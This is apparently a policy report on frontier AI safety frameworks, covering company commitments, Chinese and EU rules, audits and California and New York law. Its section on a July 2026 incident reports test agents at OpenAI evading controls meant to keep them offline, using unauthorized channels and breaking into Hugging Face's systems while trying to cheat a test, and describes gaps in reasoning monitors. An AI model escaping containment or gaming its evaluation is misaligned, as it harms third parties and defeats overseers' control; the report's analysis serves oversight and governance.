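| Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI | China | No published framework | No |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | China | No published framework | No |

A published framework can differ greatly from those of the Forum's members. METR found that Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. These harms are serious, but customers cannot assume that every framework deals with biological weapons.

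xAI matters most among the American companies outside the Forum, because it builds models at the frontier. It has published five versions of its framework, including a draft, and has never explained the changes between them. Between December 2025 and June 2026 it made 44 material changes, of which Zhu counted 24 as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and moved the company from fourth place to seventh.

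Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, promised at Seoul to publish a framework but hasn't done so. It came last in the institute's index, and the index's reviewers found that its leaders played down, and sometimes dismissed, severe risks. But Mistral has signed the EU code, which requires signatories with the most advanced models to give their frameworks to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. If one of Mistral's models is covered, the AI Office may have a framework that the public hasn't seen.

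The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, but its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many of the signatories are smaller European firms that the chapter is unlikely to affect. Meta is the only Forum member missing from the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected those on transparency and copyright. No Chinese developer has signed.

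A company that refuses must still follow the law. If Meta's models fall under the Act's safety obligations, Meta must meet them and show compliance in some other way. The list is therefore a better guide to which companies accept a common method than to which ones the law covers.

### Chinese commitments and the Shanghai framework

Chinese developers face a check before release that has no equivalent in American law. Rules issued in August 2023 require providers whose AI services could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), the assessment mainly covers political content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. A model could pass it without anyone testing whether the model would help a novice make a weapon.

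In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them throughout their life cycle and manage vulnerabilities. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. These commitments resemble the general parts of the Seoul commitments, but as Zhang and colleagues describe them, they don't include a promise by each company to set its own thresholds.

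The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework came from research organisations. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. It sets detailed thresholds for cyber attack, biological threats and loss of control, which closely match the three domains where the Forum found an emerging consensus.

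The Shanghai framework uses two kinds of line to sort risks into three tiers. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should strengthen protections and oversight before continuing, much as a Western company would after a model crossed a capability threshold. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". OpenAI's threshold is more specific, requiring that a model give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Without such details, two developers could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the Chinese line. The framework does suggest tests, including two public biology benchmarks, and recommends predicting danger before training starts from the relationship between a model's size and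 its abilities.

Official guidance has moved in the same direction. A framework from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, updated in September 2025, covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make developers adopt frameworks, so they have a reason to emphasise the common ground. But they also report that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber attack, but did not release the findings.

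China and the West therefore already share the same domains and, in part, the same thresholds. But no major Chinese developer has both published thresholds for its own models and said what it will do when a model crosses them. Companies may have internal rules, but competitors can't rely on rules they don't know about.

### What open-weight models leave uncovered

The gap in coverage matters more because many leading Chinese developers release their models' weights. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so a safeguard on a closed model could by itself keep an ability from attackers for only about that long. Suppose a closed model crosses a cyber threshold in January with good safeguards, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in July with none. The safeguards have given defenders six valuable months to find and fix flaws in their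 software. Six months would help less against biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines usually take longer to prepare.

Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to include the manner of release in a threshold. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*) by the chance of success (*P*) and the harm done by each success (*h*). They do this with AI and without it, add up the differences, and multiply the total by an exposure factor (*s*):

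additional yearly harm = *s* × Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

Subscript 1 means with AI, and subscript 0 means without it. The factor *s* is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's own service, and lower when only vetted customers can. It can exceed 1 for open-weight models, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

In Anterola and colleagues' worked example, public access to a leading model adds about $68 billion of cyber harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. A company that controls access could try to do this, but exposure can't be reduced once the weights are released. The dollar figures are only illustrative, since Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves and left out the help that AI gives defenders. Their starting estimate of cybercrime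 losses could also be five times too high, in which case public access would still add nearly $14 billion.

Open-weight releases can also lead companies that do have frameworks to loosen their practices, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind all consider rival models when judging their own.

Compute thresholds can miss these models too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out in October that DeepSeek's latest models had used too little computation to fall under California's law. US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe's lower threshold would cover more models, but copies that people had already downloaded would keep working even if a regulator acted against the developer.

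## What holds companies to their commitments

A company that publishes a framework can still ignore it, or rewrite it when a promise becomes expensive. Unless the law requires it to keep its promises, the pressure to do so has to come from people and organisations it depends on, such as staff, customers and investors.

### What a company stands to lose

The Frontier Model Forum considers applicants' safety records, but it has published no procedure for suspending or expelling members. Because members run and fund the Forum, a company's competitors would decide whether to expel it and would have to replace its fees. Expulsion could also do harm, because the company would stop receiving warnings about jailbreaks that work on its own models. No company had left the Forum as of June 2026, so the threat of expulsion is untested.

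Bad publicity has probably made a company more open at least once. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. State laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report this, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an attack by an AI agent. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive called on OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day the company signalled that it would publish a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). The report came out on 26 August.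 OpenAI might have published it anyway, but the order of events suggests that the pressure helped.

Publicity has less effect when a company quietly lowers a standard, because nobody has yet been harmed and complained. The Future of Life Institute has published grades for companies since November 2024. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that four leading companies weakened their promises to pause in the same period.

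Staff have leverage because rivals would gladly hire them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "almost without fail" those companies then become more interested in the practice. He doesn't name any practices or companies, so outsiders can't check this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that some candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

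In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that they were appealing to the government because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Staff can also weaken oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within a week. Some employees may also fear the consequences of speaking out. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company.

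Competitors sometimes copy good conduct. Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026) reports that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Agreeing required little of them, so Anthropic's conduct in July is better evidence. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published an account of three incidents it had found in its own cyber tests. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined a new alliance of more than 120 organisations that planned to analyse such incidents and flag recurring failures.

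Exaggerating a safety claim is riskier in a securities filing than in a blog post, because a company that misleads investors in a filing can face lawsuits and regulatory action. Anthropic disclosed in a November filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though no investor forced it to keep a promise. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced a delay in training its next model, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence, but it suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors.

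A customer could write the developer's framework into its contract, then claim damages or end the contract if the developer broke it. An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer skipped its own tests. These terms are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they have ever made a developer keep a promise. An insurer would also need to check whether the developer had complied, which is hard when a capability threshold depends on words such as "significant".

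### Audits of promises to governments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, information sharing and the security of model weights, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest.

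The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The Forum's members took the top six places, with an average of 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Forum membership may not have caused this gap of about 34 percentage points. Membership did help companies earn one of the 30 points, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but that point adds only 3.3 percentage points. Selection is a more likely cause. The Forum admits only companies that publish safety guidelines, and the audit gave credit only for published evidence. The promises were also written with the largest developers in mind, since several hardly applied to companies that mostly use other firms' models.

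Wang and colleagues also found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Signing early seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer. Six of the first seven belong to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average, although it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by the time of the audit.

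Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

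The scores measure public evidence of effort, so they can understate or overstate what companies did. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have done more than they disclosed. But most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they had no such products. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. The audit does not cover the companies' conduct since 2024.

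The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to audit in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a framework. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observed that customers, governments and other developers often can't tell whether companies do. At the time, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission third-party compliance reviews.

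The strongest promise signatories made at Seoul was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds (quoted by Zhang and colleagues). It is also the hardest to audit, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. A company could loosen a threshold, release the model and still claim to have kept its word.

### The AI Safety Index

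The Future of Life Institute assesses a wider range of conduct. The July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index has 37 indicators in six areas, drawing on public material and a survey of the companies. Each member of the expert panel chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first overall with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. On this scale an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

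| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable AI) | D+ | D+ | D | F |

All four companies got their lowest grades for existential safety. The first three did best on information sharing, which depends largely on what they choose to publish. These grades fit the White House audit, in which companies found it easier to describe their models than to show that they had secured them.

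The Index reflects expert judgement and does not directly measure whether companies keep their commitments. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of the indicators concern present-day harms, which frontier AI frameworks mostly leave out. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's July revision of its policy.

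### How four companies rewrote their frameworks

Each audit covers only one point in time, and Zhu's comparison of successive versions showed that the frameworks changed a great deal between audits. The table lists the main changes at the four companies that the Index criticised for retreating from promises to pause.

| Company and period | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed | Reason the company gave |
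|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 to July 2026 | Regular public Risk Reports; approval by the board and a separate trust when marginal risk plays a major role | The general promise to pause without adequate safeguards, which now covers only two situations | If one careful company paused, the least careful would set the pace |
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Explicit criteria for choosing which risks to track | Persuasion as a tracked risk; fixed requirements, which OpenAI may now relax if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Other company rules would cover persuasion; a rival's release could change the risk landscape |
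| Google DeepMind, 2025 to April 2026 | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use | A limit on which rival models it could compare itself with; a numerical example of faster AI research | Some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them; its thresholds were now "sharpened" |
| Meta, 2025 to April 2026 | Loss of control as a risk; a baseline closer to a static one | Its earlier, firmer promise to pause | Meta called the new version more rigorous overall |

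The Index's reviewers called these retreats a "moving goalpost" that had undermined frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The companies could reply that an unconditional promise was never credible, and that a weaker promise they will keep is more informative to the public than one they would abandon as soon as a rival pulled ahead. This argument defends the honesty of the new policies, but an international minimum requires promises that hold when a rival pulls ahead.

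A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by revising it first. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Critics could object to the change, but Anthropic had not breached the policy in force at release. A rule that changes take effect only after some months, or only for later models, would keep companies from avoiding a breach this way.

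It is unclear whether any company has used a competitor clause. The Index's summary reports that some companies cited conditions about competitors when they weakened their pledges, but it identifies no release that depended on one. OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, would have to announce an adjustment, so the lack of an announcement is stronger evidence that OpenAI has not made one.

### The Hugging Face incident

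The July 2026 break-in shows how the shared practices performed when something went wrong. OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels, and entered parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems. An unreleased, highly capable research model drove most of this activity. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone.

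Testing for dangerous abilities is the most widely shared practice, and OpenAI was doing it. It ran these tests without the protections it applies to released products, and the Forum's guidance accepts that testers may need a model that refuses less. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the usual ChatGPT software and instructions. But testing with those protections might have understated the models' abilities, so a stronger barrier between the test and the outside world is a better remedy than adding them.

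OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it knew about the agents' actions.

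In late May an internal team had also seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what these warning signs meant. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

The companies' frameworks offered limited protection because many of their safeguards apply at release, and the model responsible was never meant for release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had just recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before allowing it broadly, rather than after. Google DeepMind's framework does not require misuse safeguards for internal use because the company trusts its checks on staff. Those checks would not have helped in this case because the danger came from the model.

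OpenAI could have used the Forum's information-sharing agreement to warn the other members, but whether it did is not public. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had noted in November 2025 that details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had recommended voluntary sharing for near-misses and less serious events, and narrow definitions for mandatory reports. Under that division, reporting a break-in that killed nobody and caused limited financial loss could easily be voluntary. The Forum had published a brief on the security of AI agents in June, but it did not bind OpenAI.

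Outside assessment worked better, though it began only after the damage. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August. OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI chose to admit these outsiders, and another developer could have refused.

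OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and the company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. It now requires monitoring for training runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. California sued the company in November. These serious consequences came from OpenAI itself, the public and a state government, and none depended on a shared industry rule. They may still lead other developers to monitor their internal tests more closely, now that they know what a failure looks like.

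### Anthropic's November delay

Amodei uses "Race to the Top" for the idea that a leading company can raise standards by example. The company shows that a practice is feasible, and competition for recruits, customers and good publicity then pushes rivals to match it. On 30 November 2026 he gave an example. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models while it improved its filters against misuse.

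Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay. Amodei had called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

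Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland estimated that this would matter more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Each wait slows researchers only a little because they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The two estimates are not independent, since they come from the same forecasting model, and they concern different milestones.

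Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. The forecasts support Häggström's view that these measures gain little time, but they don't measure the benefit Anthropic gave as its reason. Six weeks of work on security could prevent the theft of this model even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

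Mowshowitz raised a different objection, that a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but leading also pushes those rivals to build more capable models faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. The delay alone can't show who is right, because rivals had only days to respond before this was written. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on the same day, but that was a call for common rules, and it had paused its own training after a break-in by its agents.

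Anthropic's written policy promises a delay in only two situations, and Amodei presented this delay as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard. The decision is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes delay training when nobody has required it to. But Anthropic could have started training on schedule without breaking a published promise, and a rival that starts on schedule now will face no penalty.

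## How industry practice enters law

California now penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, so some company commitments are no longer purely voluntary. Industry practice can also gain legal force when a regulator accepts an industry-backed text as a way to show compliance, an agency draws on company practice in official guidance, a court uses that practice to judge whether a company took reasonable care, or an international body adopts it as a standard.

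### State laws that refer to industry practice

SB 53, which the governor of California signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

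The clause only requires a company to describe its approach. A company would satisfy it by saying that it had studied the Forum's report on cyber risk and adopted half of it, and probably also by explaining why it had adopted none of it. The Act doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or name an organisation that produces them, so each company decides whose consensus counts. The legislature wrote that companies were "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in the reports they publish when they release a model.

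An industry practice becomes binding on a company once the company writes it into its framework, because the Act penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose company A promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, while company B promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. A has broken the law, and B probably hasn't, so the Act gives companies a reason to prefer B's wording. A company can also loosen its framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

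The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest companies in this category, with revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company that expected to lose more than the penalty by delaying a release would have little financial reason to comply, although penalties for several violations would add up and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity.

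The legislature fixed some definitions that companies can't rewrite. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that the public can already get, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't argue that a danger falls outside the law because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This is closer to Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI than to a test of marginal risk. But companies still set their own capability thresholds, so the definition doesn't stop them from considering rivals' models when they choose safeguards.

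California's legislators acknowledged that they were building on company practice. They found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting enough. Several of the ten subjects match elements that METR had found in company policies, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and rules for updating the framework. The list omits conditions for halting development and a promise to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, two elements that could burden a company much more. It does include risks from internal use, and developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

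California's governor described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025). New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law. The table compares California's law with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended.

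| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty for breaking its own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
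| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The two laws refer to industry practice in almost identical terms. The words "in detail" give New York a better argument against a company that describes its methods in a sentence or two. The new office can also make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its running costs. But the amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the part of the original bill that would have taken away some of companies' control over release decisions. The Act now largely requires companies to keep their promises and publish information.

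New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so it could cover a foreign developer with enough revenue and a large enough model. This gives the two states some reach beyond American companies, but they don't set a common level of safety, because a foreign company would have to publish a framework of its own design.

### Best practice and state of the art in the EU

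The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It leaves most of the detail to other documents, of which the code of practice is the most important for frontier models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. More than 1,400 people took part, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The experts held workshops for model providers before publishing drafts, which gave developers a direct channel to the drafters. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and that providers keep considerable discretion over how to comply.

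The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of such models as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". Signatories promise a state-of-the-art framework and recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

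Suppose every developer tests for biological misuse with studies of 40 people. A university then publishes an affordable method that gives clearer results, and other laboratories reproduce it. The state of the art has probably changed, but best practice hasn't, because the developers haven't accepted the new method. A signatory that kept using the old studies could fall short of the code even though its competitors use them too. In California, the same company could comply by describing its old method.

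Neither the Act nor the code settles who decides what the state of the art is. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which summarises a memo by the think tank The Future Society and researchers at Oxford, proposes that a state-of-the-art measure should be feasible for companies to adopt, strike the best balance between effectiveness and burden, and be open to independent checks. Anyone could submit evidence for a measure, and the AI Office would decide. The signatories already have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The Future Society also wants a register of state-of-the-art measures, because the taskforce informs only the companies. If the AI Office made no such decisions, companies could treat their own shared practice as the state of the art.

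The code also makes some firm demands on subjects that the Forum's guidance left open:

- A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and log every change with the reasons.
- It must assess four risks, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three match the Forum's consensus, and Google DeepMind is the only Forum member known to have a threshold for the fourth.
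- One type of attacker has a precise definition: about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.
- An "independent external" assessor can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The Forum had said only that assessors needed sustainable funding.

The code also limits how a developer can use older models to justify doing less work. A new model can qualify for lighter requirements if it is similar to a "safe reference model". The developer must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A rival's closed model will rarely qualify, because the developer would need access to its parameters. One weakness is that the developer can choose a model that was already on the market when the code was published, even if that model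 never went through the code's full assessment.

### What signing the code does

Companies that sign the code can withdraw at any time. Following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, but it changes how regulators treat a company. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus on whether signatories kept to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures, and the Commission expects it to explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta, which rejected the code, could therefore still have to compare its own measures with it.

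This makes the code a stronger benchmark than its voluntary status suggests. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, though the Act doesn't specify whether companies could then still comply by other means. If a code fails or proves inadequate, the Commission can write common rules instead. Companies have a reason to help write a workable code, because they might prefer it to the Commission's rules.

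### Comparing the code with company documents

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared companies' existing practices with the 16 safety and security commitments in the code's third draft, released in March 2025. For each measure, the researchers looked for relevant passages in public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards, from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies. They did not assess whether any company complied.

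The result shows that most of the draft had some precedent in industry, but not that most companies already did most of what it required. If five of 13 companies had published something relevant to a measure, it may still have been a new demand on the other eight. A relevant quotation can also describe a much weaker practice than the measure requires, as the earlier comparisons of company thresholds showed.

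The comparison doesn't establish who influenced whom. The first draft of the code appeared in November 2024, so a company that published its framework in early 2025 could have been anticipating European law. The drafters also had reason to consult the same research organisations that had advised the companies. Still, industry is more likely to have influenced the code's basic structure than the reverse, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks with thresholds in 2023, before work on the code began. The drafters seem to have gone further than the companies on details such as the definition of an independent assessor.

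### From the code to harmonised standards

Developers can rely on the code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers, so the authorities must prove that it doesn't comply. Signing the code doesn't create this presumption, so a standard with the same content would protect companies better.

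CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing harmonised standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as medical devices. On 12 July 2026 they adopted one on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Standards for general-purpose models are much further behind. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission wanted to try out the code before starting on these, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

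The change would also give different people control of the text. The AI Office appointed the experts who led the code's drafting, whereas experts join a CEN or CENELEC committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend some meetings but don't draft the standards, which the Commission checks before listing. A developer that has spent years complying with the code will probably want the standard to resemble it, so early choices in the code could remain in the standard long after the code is replaced.

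### The first European enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The AI Office had promised that, in the first year of the obligations, it would not treat signatories as breaking the code if they hadn't yet implemented all of it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

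The first enforcement cases may arise from the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the European Commission asked both companies for information, and on 6 December it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

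The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research. According to the people Bloomberg spoke to, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers disputed in October that the Act applied to such research. Both companies had signed the code, promising to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission says the code creates no obligations beyond the Act. If the research exemption covers these tests, the companies may have broken a promise in the code without breaking the law. A ruling in the Commission's favour would make the code's promises about internal testing matter much more, since many of the companies' own safeguards apply only at release.

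### Official guidance from NIST

The US government has no comparable powers over frontier models in general, and most federal guidance on testing them is voluntary. State law offers one way to make such guidance binding. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" on incident reporting if it is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document instead breaks Californian law if it then fails to comply. New York has copied this provision. A guide from NIST or its AI testing centre, CAISI, could therefore come to carry penalties without a vote in Congress, though only for incident reporting.

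This means the Forum's comments to federal agencies could carry more weight than their focus on voluntary measures suggests. In September 2025, the Forum commented on an outline from a project in which NIST collects comments, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and submits it to a private standards body to develop by consensus. The outline stage is an effective time to influence a standard, because later participants tend to argue within the outline's scope and vocabulary. The Forum answered CAISI's questions about AI agents at a similarly early stage.

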